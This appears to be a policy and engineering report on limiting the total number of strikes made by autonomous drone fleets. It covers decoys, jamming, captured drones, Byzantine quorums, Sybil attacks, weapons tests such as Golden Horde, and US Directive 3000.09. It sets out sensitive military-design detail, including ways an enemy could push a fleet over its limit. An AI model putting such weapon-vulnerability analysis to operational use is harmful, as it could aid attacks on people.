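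A decoy can help the enemy even when the drones suspect it. Litnarovych's *How This 100-Year-Old War Trick Is Outsmarting Russian Drones in Ukraine* reports a decoy designer's view that doubt slows an attacker's decisions. Many decoys also contain heat sources that imitate real vehicles in infrared, so a second look with a thermal camera may not reveal whether the target is real. Decoys also carry a risk for the enemy, because careless use can prompt more thorough reconnaissance, as Ukrainska Pravda's source warned.

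Ignoring everything that looks like a decoy would be dangerous. *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks* (Rushton, 2026) reports that Russia has enlarged the Gerbera decoy drone and given it a 25-kilogram warhead. Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses* reports that Russia has also fitted mock air-to-air missiles to Shaheds to attract interceptors. False signals can therefore make a weapon look harmless or lead defenders to prioritize a drone that is less dangerous than it looks.

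A commander could make strikes on doubtful targets use more of the budget, for instance one right if the software is at least 80% confident and two otherwise. This favours clear targets when there are any. But the software is only 25% confident about each of the 48 identical vehicles, so the fleet makes only six strikes and destroys 1.5 real vehicles on average. Every strike should use at least one right, because using less for clear targets would let the fleet exceed 12 strikes.

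Holding some rights in reserve helps if better targets may appear later. In a similar problem, called k-max search, a seller has k items and sees one price at a time. *Risk-Sensitive Online Algorithms* (2024) describes a solution in which the seller sets k rising thresholds and sells each item at the first price above that item's threshold. According to *The Online Pause and Resume Problem* (2023), such thresholds hedge against the chance that all later prices will be as bad as possible.

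Suppose the value of a strike, after allowing for the chance of a decoy, ranges from 1 to 9. With 12 strike rights, the standard thresholds for using them rise from about 2.1 for the first strike to 7.8 for the twelfth. They guarantee at least 47% of the value that perfect foresight would have achieved, provided the fleet uses any leftover rights before time runs out. A seller can reasonably accept that condition, but a fleet that followed it would send drones against doubtful targets just to use up its rights. If the fleet keeps its leftover rights instead, it loses the guarantee and may have passed over real targets to save rights it never used. Thresholds also fail against decoys that look valuable enough to pass all of them.

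The commander could also approve more strikes when the budget runs out, but this improves the odds of hitting real vehicles only if the reviewer learns from the footage what the decoys look like. If 12 strikes have destroyed three real vehicles and nine decoys, a quarter of the remaining 36 targets are real, so another 12 strikes at the same odds would destroy only three more real vehicles on average. Reviewing those 12 strikes at five minutes each takes an hour, and an enemy that keeps the requests coming may also tire the reviewer into approving them out of habit.

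### Waiting until the budget runs out

An enemy that knows the limit can count explosions to tell when the fleet has reached it. If a rolling limit allows 12 strikes per hour and the fleet makes all 12 between 14:00 and 14:05, the limit prevents any more until 15:00, which gives the enemy 55 minutes to move its trucks. To lose fewer trucks, the enemy can show decoys first and keep the trucks hidden until the twelfth strike. The enemy still takes a risk, because the commander may approve more strikes at any time.

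A token bucket that holds four strikes and gains eight an hour shortens the adversary's safe period. After the bucket empties, the next strike becomes available within seven and a half minutes. But the bucket allows at most four strikes at once, which may be too few against a column that will soon disappear.

The war in Ukraine offers a partial parallel. Welsch (2026) reports in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX* that Russia launched 253 cruise missiles in July 2026, up from 82 in June, and 123 ballistic missiles, up from 94. Ukraine was short of Patriot interceptors and stopped only 28% of the ballistic missiles. According to Ukrainian military intelligence, Russia had changed its missile production to exploit the shortage, though Welsch also lists political reasons for the attacks. Ukraine's shortage was harder to fix than an exhausted strike budget, because a commander can approve more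 strikes in minutes but can't produce more interceptors.

The enemy can also keep rights out of use by delaying messages. Suppose drone 8 calls off an attack at 14:10 and returns its right, but jamming delays the message until 14:40. For those 30 minutes, the counter has to treat the right as outstanding. If this happened to all 12 rights, the fleet would have to stop without making a strike.

Delayed reports of real strikes also block rights for too long if the ground station dates each strike from the arrival of the report. If a report of a strike at 14:05 arrives at 14:25, the station blocks a right until 15:25 instead of 15:05. The release controller can prevent this by adding the time of the strike to each report and signing the report digitally. But the budget then depends on the drone's clock. If someone has set the clock back, the strike looks older than it is, and the station restores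 the right too early.

Keeping the limit secret makes it harder for the enemy to time its moves, but the enemy can work out the limit if the fleet stops after 12 strikes on several occasions. Randomising the limit could keep the enemy uncertain, though there seems to be no published study of this. Suppose the software picks a limit from 8 to 12 each hour, with equal chances. After eight strikes, the chance that the fleet has finished for the hour is one in five. After ten, it is one in three, so an enemy that moves then is more likely than not to face another strike. The enemy can't be certain that the fleet has finished until after the twelfth strike.

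The average limit in this example is ten, so randomising reduces the number of strikes available to the commander by up to two an hour on average. A range of 8 to 16 would raise the average to 12, but it would allow limits above the commander's maximum. Even with a random limit, if the fleet ignores obvious targets for ten minutes, the enemy can guess that the budget is empty, unless the commander sometimes holds back a few rights to use at that point.

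A random limit also makes the fleet less predictable to its own side. Soldiers who expect a ninth strike may not get it, although the software could show the commander each hour's limit. Other countries can't check compliance with a secret limit, and it gives an opponent no reassurance. Publishing the maximum of 12 while keeping the lower hourly limits secret would solve much of this problem.

### Contradictory messages

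A faulty member is a platform that sends false or contradictory messages because it is broken, captured or impersonated. The bounded counter assumes that no drone does this. If drone 3 is captured while it holds one right, it could transfer that right to drone 27 in one message and to drone 30 in another. If both drones strike before they compare records, the fleet can make 13 strikes.

In the worst case, drone 3 could send the same right to all 28 drones that have none, and then use it too. With the other 11 rights, the fleet would make 40 strikes. Digital signatures alone can't prevent this, because drone 3 signed every transfer itself. A cap of one strike per drone would at least keep the total from exceeding 40.

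*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) is the classic analysis of such contradictions. In it, several generals surround a city and must agree on a plan, but some are traitors who may send different messages to different people. All the loyal generals must follow the same plan, and if the commanding general is loyal, they must follow that general's order.

With three generals, one traitor is enough to make reliable agreement impossible. Suppose a commander sends orders to two lieutenants, and the first receives "attack" but hears from the second that his order was "retreat". Either the second lieutenant is lying, or the commander sent them different orders. The first lieutenant sees the same messages in both cases and has to attack, since the commander might be loyal. By the same reasoning, a loyal second lieutenant who received "retreat" has to retreat. A traitorous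 commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack while the other retreats.

A fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what order they received, and each follows the majority. If one lieutenant lies, the two true reports outvote the false one. If the commander is the traitor, the lieutenants are all loyal, so they have the same three reports and make the same decision. Lamport and colleagues proved that coping with m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals, so 40 drones can tolerate 13 faulty members.

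The oral-message algorithm in "The Byzantine Generals Problem" is impractical for a fleet of 40 drones because tolerating m faulty members takes m + 1 rounds of messages, in which members repeatedly relay what others reported. With 13 faulty drones, the last round of a single decision would take more than 10²¹ messages.

Signed messages remove the need for 3m + 1 generals, because a lieutenant can no longer misreport the commander's order. But the method still requires that every message arrives and that the generals can tell when one of them has sent nothing. Jamming breaks both assumptions, and a silent drone might be faulty, cut off or destroyed. The paper's rule that generals retreat when no order arrives does suit a jammed fleet, because a drone should likewise not strike without a valid right to do so.

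### Quorums that allow for captured drones

Practical protocols use signed votes and larger quorums. If 40 drones decide by majority, two quorums of 21 can share only two members. If both shared drones are faulty, they can vote to give the last right to drone 27 in one quorum and to drone 30 in the other. Quorums therefore have to be large enough that any two share at least one drone that isn't faulty, because that drone won't vote for both.

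*AWARE* (2020) gives the usual quorum size for n members, up to f of them faulty, as (n + f + 1) ÷ 2, rounded up. For 40 drones, up to 13 of them faulty, the quorum is 27. Any two groups of 27 share at least 14 drones, so at least one shared drone is not faulty. *Secret Quorums* (2024) describes the same safeguard in cryptocurrencies, where it stops a user from spending one balance on two transactions. That is probably the closest published match to a shared strike budget.

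The fleet must also be able to form a quorum when the faulty drones refuse to vote, a condition that *Exploring Adaptive Byzantine Quorum Systems to Improve Latency in the WAN* (2026) calls availability. If 13 of the 40 drones stay silent, the remaining 27 are just enough for a quorum, and losing one more drone stops all votes.

The larger quorum makes jamming more effective. If jamming splits the fleet into groups of 25, 10 and 5, no group reaches the quorum of 27, so none can assign a right. With an ordinary majority quorum, the group of 25 could still assign rights. The table shows how quickly the drawbacks of the protection grow.

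| Quorum | Faulty members tolerated | Absent or silent drones that stop all votes | Silent drones the group of 25 can tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 1 | 20 | 4 |
| 22 | 3 | 19 | 3 |
| 25 | 9 | 16 | 0 |
| 27 | 13 | 14 | The group is too small |

*Flexible Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2019) describes this trade-off in general form. Larger quorums keep decisions consistent even when more members are faulty, but it then takes fewer silent members to stop the system.

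For most fleets, a quorum of 22 looks like the best choice. It tolerates three faulty members, and the group of 25 could still vote if all three were in it and stayed silent. Capturing 13 drones one at a time in flight would be difficult and expensive for the enemy. But a flaw in their shared software could give the enemy control of all 40 drones at once, and even a quorum of 27 wouldn't help then.

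Special hardware can reduce the quorum. *DuoBFT* (2020) describes a design in which a trusted component in each member prevents it from sending conflicting proposals. Ordinary decisions then need only f + 1 votes, or 14 if the fleet allows for 13 faulty drones, but replacing the leader still takes 27. In the 25/10/5 split, the group of 25 could continue to assign rights if it included the leader. If the leader were in a smaller group, no group could assign them.

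An enemy that captures a drone and takes it apart might still defeat the component. *Making Speculative BFT Resilient with Trusted Monotonic Counters* (2019) proves that a system needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f faulty ones, unless at least 2f + 1 members have a component that can't behave maliciously. A fleet of fewer than 40 drones could therefore tolerate 13 faulty ones only if at least 27 drones had such a component.

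A drone needs no vote to use a right issued before launch. But to prevent a captured drone from transferring its right twice, the fleet would have to require a vote for each transfer or ban transfers. Either rule would leave more rights stranded when jamming splits the fleet.

### Fake members

A quorum protects the fleet only if each vote comes from a different drone. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), shows that one machine can pose as many members of a network. He argues that without a central authority to certify identities, large networks can't realistically meet the conditions needed to prevent this. If one enemy radio could pose as 14 members of the example fleet, there would be more faulty members than the 13 that a quorum of 27 allows for.

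The network could give each new member a computing task that a single machine would struggle to do many times at once. But a machine with 50 times the computing power of the weakest legitimate member could still pose as 50 members. The network would also have to test every member at the same time, or one machine could pass the tests one after another under different names.

Letting existing members vouch for new ones has a similar weakness. If any five drones can admit a new member, an enemy that captures five can admit as many false members as it wants.

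A military can avoid most of this because it already has a central authority. Before launch, the commander can give each of the 40 drones its own secret key, preferably stored in tamper-resistant hardware, and load the list of valid identities onto every drone. The enemy then has to capture a drone or steal a key for each vote it gains. If all the drones shared one key, capturing a single drone would let the enemy impersonate the whole fleet.

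The fleet can't admit replacements or an ally's drones in flight unless the authority signs a new list and the list gets through. Removing a captured drone also takes a message, and drones that are cut off will keep accepting the captured drone's signature until that message reaches them.

### Filtering out extreme reports

When drones estimate a quantity, such as how many targets each part of the fleet has found, they can discard the most extreme reports. Lamport and colleagues suggest the median as one way to combine values, since a few false reports can't move it far. In 2013, Heath LeBlanc and colleagues studied a related filter that allows for F faulty members. Each member discards up to F values above its own and up to F below it, starting with the most extreme, and then averages the rest with its own value.

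Suppose a drone estimates that the fleet has found 20 targets, and six neighbours report 0, 18, 19, 21, 22 and 90. The average of all seven numbers is about 27. With F set to two, the drone discards the two lowest reports (0 and 18) and the two highest (22 and 90), then averages the remaining two with its own estimate to get 20. This removes the two extreme reports, but also two honest ones. The method works only if the network has enough links, so jamming can make it fail by removing them.

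Filtering out outliers would be dangerous for the strike count itself. If drone 14 has just made the twelfth strike, it may be the only drone with a count of 12 while the rest still have 11. The other drones would discard the only correct count, and one of them could make a thirteenth strike.

### Provoking extra strikes

Most enemies want the fleet to strike less, but some might gain if it struck more. An enemy could sacrifice decoys and cheap vehicles to show that the fleet's owner had broken a promised limit, or to draw an ally into the war. A third party that wanted two countries to fight might try to turn a small clash into one that neither government could ignore.

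Fleets are most exposed to this when their permitted total rises as drones lose contact. If each group assumes that the whole budget is its own, jamming that splits the fleet into groups of 25, 10 and 5 drones raises the possible total from 12 strikes to 27. The provoker only has to cut the links while enough apparent targets are in view. The fleet's own software then allows the extra strikes, so the provoker doesn't have to break any encryption or take over a drone.

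False messages can cause a fleet to exceed a limit of 12 strikes if its drones rely on a reported total to decide whether to strike. If a faulty drone keeps reporting three strikes after the fleet has made 12, the others may continue striking. An adversary could also exploit a self-defence exemption by shooting at the drones, if the exemption lets them make extra strikes in response.

Signed records from the release controllers might later help show the other side that jamming caused the overshoot, but that side may already have retaliated. Even with the records, it may blame the owner for choosing software that strikes more when the links fail.

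A fleet that needs a right for every strike isn't exposed in this way. The enemy can still stop some strikes the commander wanted, but the owner bears most of that loss. Extra strikes harm people who had no say in the design, so the choice between the two failures shouldn't depend only on which would harm the owner more.

The owner could go further and load only 12 munitions, one on each of 12 drones. No false message or software fault could then produce a thirteenth strike. But an unarmed drone can't use a strike right that another drone sends it, so the fleet would lose strikes as it would with fixed shares.

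An adversary who can't deceive the drones may try to deceive the commander, for example by staging an attack so that the commander approves more strikes. Requiring a second person to approve the strikes would make this harder, but would also delay help when the attack is real.

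## Limits in tested and fielded collaborative weapons

Militaries have tested weapons that divide targets among themselves, and Ukraine has used some in combat. Public accounts of these weapons describe who picks the targets, where the weapons may search and sometimes what they do when something goes wrong, but rarely how many strikes a whole group may make. Such a limit may still exist in classified orders or in the software. The clearest precedent for a fixed total is from the Cold War, when the US Army planned to use tactical nuclear weapons in "packages", each with a set number of weapons.

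### The Golden Horde tests

Golden Horde was a US Air Force programme for bombs that share information and divide up targets after release. Engineers fitted the Small Diameter Bomb, a guided glide bomb, with a radio, a seeker that detects GPS jammers and a processor that chose among "plays", preset group behaviours that the bombs could start only under certain conditions. According to Defense News' *US Air Force gears up for first flight test of Golden Horde*, mission planners would load the rules of engagement before take-off, and the pilot would release the bombs much as usual.

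In the first test, on December 15, 2020, an F-16 released two of the bombs. Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL demonstrates first-ever collaborative weapon technologies* reports that the bombs quickly made radio contact and detected a jammer. Their preloaded rules did not make the jammer the highest-priority target, so the bombs identified the two targets that ranked highest. But someone had loaded the weapon software incorrectly, and the guidance commands never reached the bombs' navigation systems. Both bombs hit a fail-safe location instead. Scott called the test only a partial success in *AFRL completes first Golden Horde collaborative weapon demonstration*.

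The radio links worked, so the test doesn't show what the bombs would do if jamming separated them. It does show a problem with any rule that requires a munition to stop, because a bomb in the air has to land somewhere. If the example fleet dropped such bombs, a bomb that went to its fail-safe point would still use up a strike right, since the bomb couldn't be used again.

The fault could also have caused later weapons to skip targets that had not been destroyed. The two bombs had chosen their targets over a working network, so a shared record of those choices would have listed both as taken. The number of bombs used would have been correct, but both targets would have survived.

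Four bombs flew in the second test, on February 19, 2021. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb second flight demonstration* reports that the bombs identified a target that appeared during the flight, followed their preset rules and assigned themselves to several targets. In the final test, on May 25, two F-16s released six bombs at the same time, four from one aircraft and two from the other, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb flight demonstrations* (2021). Aerotech News reports that the bombs struck every planned target.

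Each bomb could strike only once, so the total number of strikes could not exceed two, four and six. By deciding how many bombs to release, the aircrews in effect set a limit that needed no radio. It was also the loosest possible limit for a given number of bombs. There seems to be no published rule that would have let six bombs fly but only four strike. The same hardware could support such a rule by sending the other two bombs to the fail-safe point, but those two would be wasted.

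The laboratory calls the bombs semi-autonomous because they follow preloaded rules and use only approved plays. Under Pentagon policy, however, a weapon is semi-autonomous only if an operator selected its targets. A bomb could follow every rule and still choose a target that no person had selected. If nobody had selected the target that appeared in the second test, the bombs exceeded the policy's definition.

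Golden Horde was never fielded in this form. After the first test, the laboratory said it did not intend to field the technology on the Small Diameter Bomb and saw the work as a foundation for other weapons.

### CODE and OFFSET

The CODE programme (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment), run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, developed software to help drones cooperate when jamming cuts off satellite navigation and most of their communications. In Arizona tests that DARPA announced in 2019, the drones began under a mission commander's supervision and kept following the mission plan when their links failed. A fleet that behaved this way would need its strike limit on board from the start, since the commander could not send one after the links failed.

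DARPA's OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) program, which held its last field experiment in 2021, aimed to let small infantry units direct up to 250 air and ground robots in cities. The operator chose a tactic and the robots worked out how to carry it out. DARPA emphasized the number of robots, and there seems to be no published limit on how many times a swarm could use force.

### Ukrainian software and the Swedish test

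People still make some of the decisions when drones use software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer. In an attack that The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025, soldiers chose a Russian position as the target, and the software let three drones decide among themselves when to strike.

Human approval of targets limits the total number of strikes only if each approval covers a known number. Suppose an operator approves four enemy positions and sends 25 drones. If the software may send any number of drones against each position, it can use all 25. If each approval covers at most three strikes, the total can't exceed 12. There seems to be no public description of how Swarmer's software counts strikes, or of what its drones are allowed to do after they lose contact with one another.

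The Swedish test that Amir reported in September 2026 limited where the drone could operate, because the drone relied on a human-drawn map. Only one drone took part, so the test provides no evidence of how a fleet would share a limit.

American practice is harder to judge. The Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies its autonomy policy to specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). No US swarm programme seems to have published its control rules in 2026, so the policy is the best public evidence.

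### US Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued the policy, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to a March 2026 briefing by the Congressional Research Service (2026). On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon until September 3 to update it and required a review every year after that. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* appeared. It is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon has since issued a new version, so the 2023 text may no longer be in force.

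#### Time, area and other constraints

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete engagements within a time frame and geographic area consistent with commanders' and operators' intentions. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get more operator input before continuing. The 2012 version of this requirement covered only the time frame.

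These conditions limit where and when the weapons may strike but not how often, so each of the 40 drones in the example fleet could strike once without violating them.

The directive also covers "other relevant environmental and operational constraints". A commander could reasonably count a limit of 12 strikes as one of these, and a drone would then have to stop or ask before making the thirteenth. But the directive doesn't mention a number of engagements, so its wording doesn't require a commander to set one. It also refers to how a weapon system completes its engagements, without specifying whether 40 drones are one system or how each should find out what the others have done.

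The directive refers to the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms, which defines a weapon system as a combination of one or more weapons with the equipment and people needed to use them. Like the UN draft, this definition could cover either one drone or a whole fleet.

#### Why extra strikes may not count as failures

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) is meant to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that lead to "unintended engagements". Its glossary defines these as uses of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage.

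This definition fits a drone that hits a school bus much better than it fits one that makes a thirteenth strike on an enemy truck. The commander intended enemy trucks to be targets but wanted fewer strikes on them. A tester who checked each target would find 40 correct engagements. To catch the excess strikes, the test would need a separate pass mark for the total.

The testing rules leave room for fleet-level tests because they require an analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behaviour that appears when parts of a system interact with each other or their surroundings. Testers could fly or simulate the whole fleet and count the strikes. They would need to include conditions that raise the total, such as many targets at once or a split network, because a quiet trial with four targets could never exceed a limit of twelve strikes.

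The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon also allows one human decision to cover many strikes. Such a weapon may engage only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. If an operator selects a formation of 40 tanks, 40 drones could each strike one of them and still count as semi-autonomous. The rule bars the drones from striking other tanks but doesn't limit the number of strikes on the formation.

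#### Lost communications

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if communications degraded or failed, they would not select and engage targets that an authorised person had not already selected.

Even the 2012 rule did not limit the total number of strikes. Suppose an operator approves a list of 40 trucks so that the fleet can strike any 12 of them, and jamming then isolates every drone. The rule would stop a drone from attacking a truck that wasn't on the list, but every drone could still attack trucks that were, so the fleet could strike more than 12.

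The 2023 directive omits the sentence. Its glossary lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of failure, alongside software errors and decoys. Designers must reduce the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives. According to the glossary, this doesn't mean seeking the lowest possible risk by never engaging. A drone that continues to strike after losing contact could therefore comply if its designers had made unintended engagements unlikely enough.

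The omission matters less than it seems, because a drone that needs a human to select targets while its link works, but may select them itself if the link fails, has an autonomous mode. Under the 2023 text, a weapon with both modes generally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three again before fielding. The Pentagon replaced a specific design rule with a review whose results it seldom publishes. Reviewers must check, among other things, that the weapon stays within its time frame and area, but the directive does not require them to check a fleet's total actions.

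#### What the review leaves out

Some autonomous weapons don't need the senior review. One exemption covers weapons that defend a local area against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they select only equipment as targets and operators supervise them. In 2012 this exemption covered the defence of crewed installations and platforms. The 2023 version of the directive added networked defence and also exempts supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels. A fleet of interceptors protecting other drones could qualify, and the directive doesn't limit the number of interceptions.

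Supervision means that operators can end engagements before unacceptable damage occurs. Jamming can prevent this during the kind of attack the exemption is meant for. The definition depends on how engineers designed the weapon, and the directive doesn't specify whether the weapon still counts as supervised once the link is down. A fixed allowance on each interceptor would at least limit the number of mistakes until contact returned.

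An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change enough to fall outside the original approval. Fleet size is not one of these criteria, so a military could go from 12 drones to 60 without another review unless officials treated the larger fleet as a change of mission. Under a per-platform cap, the larger fleet would be allowed five times as many strikes.

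The directive also excludes unarmed platforms and autonomous systems that aren't weapon systems. It might not cover the software that divides targets among the drones if that software ran on a ground computer and officials didn't count it as part of the weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software-driven kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. Reviewers could then set a single fleet limit for the planner that directs all 40 drones. Drones that divide targets without a central planner would still need a shared budget.

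### Weapons control orders in air defence

Air-defence commanders have long controlled many weapons with a single order. CNAS (2021) describes SAGE, a computer network that directed the air defence of the continental United States from the late 1950s. It combined radar reports into tracks and showed operators which defences within range could intercept a target. The operators then ordered those defences to engage. Later, SAGE could send updates to the weapons without a person in between.

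US and NATO forces use three standard orders to set how freely weapons may be fired. Under "weapons free", units may fire at any target they haven't positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at targets they have positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", they may fire only in self-defence or in response to a formal order.

An order such as "weapons tight" can apply to every unit in an area, which makes it a group-level limit. It takes only a few words to send and works the same way for four launchers or 40. But it limits which targets units may engage, not how many. If 40 launchers under this order each identify a different hostile aircraft, all of them may fire.

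A commander could use the orders as a rough budget by switching the example fleet from "tight" to "hold" after the twelfth strike. Like any stop order, the switch could come too late to prevent some strikes, and a drone that never received it would remain under "tight".

American air-defence doctrine has a mode called "autonomous operation" for units that lose all contact with higher headquarters. The term predates today's autonomous weapons and refers to units under human command, whose commander takes full responsibility for controlling the unit's weapons and engaging hostile targets. When communication is lost, the decision therefore passes to a person who can assess the situation and show restraint. If a drone followed the same practice, the decision would pass to its software, and no person would be there to notice that a neighbouring unit had just fired at the same aircraft.

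### Packages of tactical nuclear weapons

The US Army's plans for tactical nuclear war came closer to a shared budget. In the 1970s and 1980s, its doctrine grouped nuclear weapons into packages, each with a set number of weapons of specified yields, for use in a specified area, during a limited time and for a particular military purpose. Commanders prepared packages in advance, and only the president could authorise their use.

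Suppose a package contained 12 weapons for stopping an armoured breakthrough in one valley within 24 hours. Several artillery and missile units might fire them, but the limit of 12 would apply to all the units together. Adding another artillery battery would give the commander more ways to deliver the weapons but would not raise the limit.

Fixing the yields also kept units from doing more damage with the same number of weapons. A budget for drones could similarly specify both the type and number of munitions, so that a fleet could not replace 12 small charges with 12 heavy bombs and stay within its limit.

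The packages also resemble strike leases, since each release covered only a limited period. A unit could not fire until it received a release message, so it had no permission to fire if communications failed before the message arrived. If they failed afterward, the unit could act only within the package it already had.

The practice is harder to transfer to drones than the wording is. Guards, locks and teams of people controlled each nuclear weapon, and planners expected the approval process to take hours. A drone may have seconds to act, and a software counter takes the place of the crew. The United States never used a package in war, so there is no combat record of whether units cut off from headquarters would have kept to the total.
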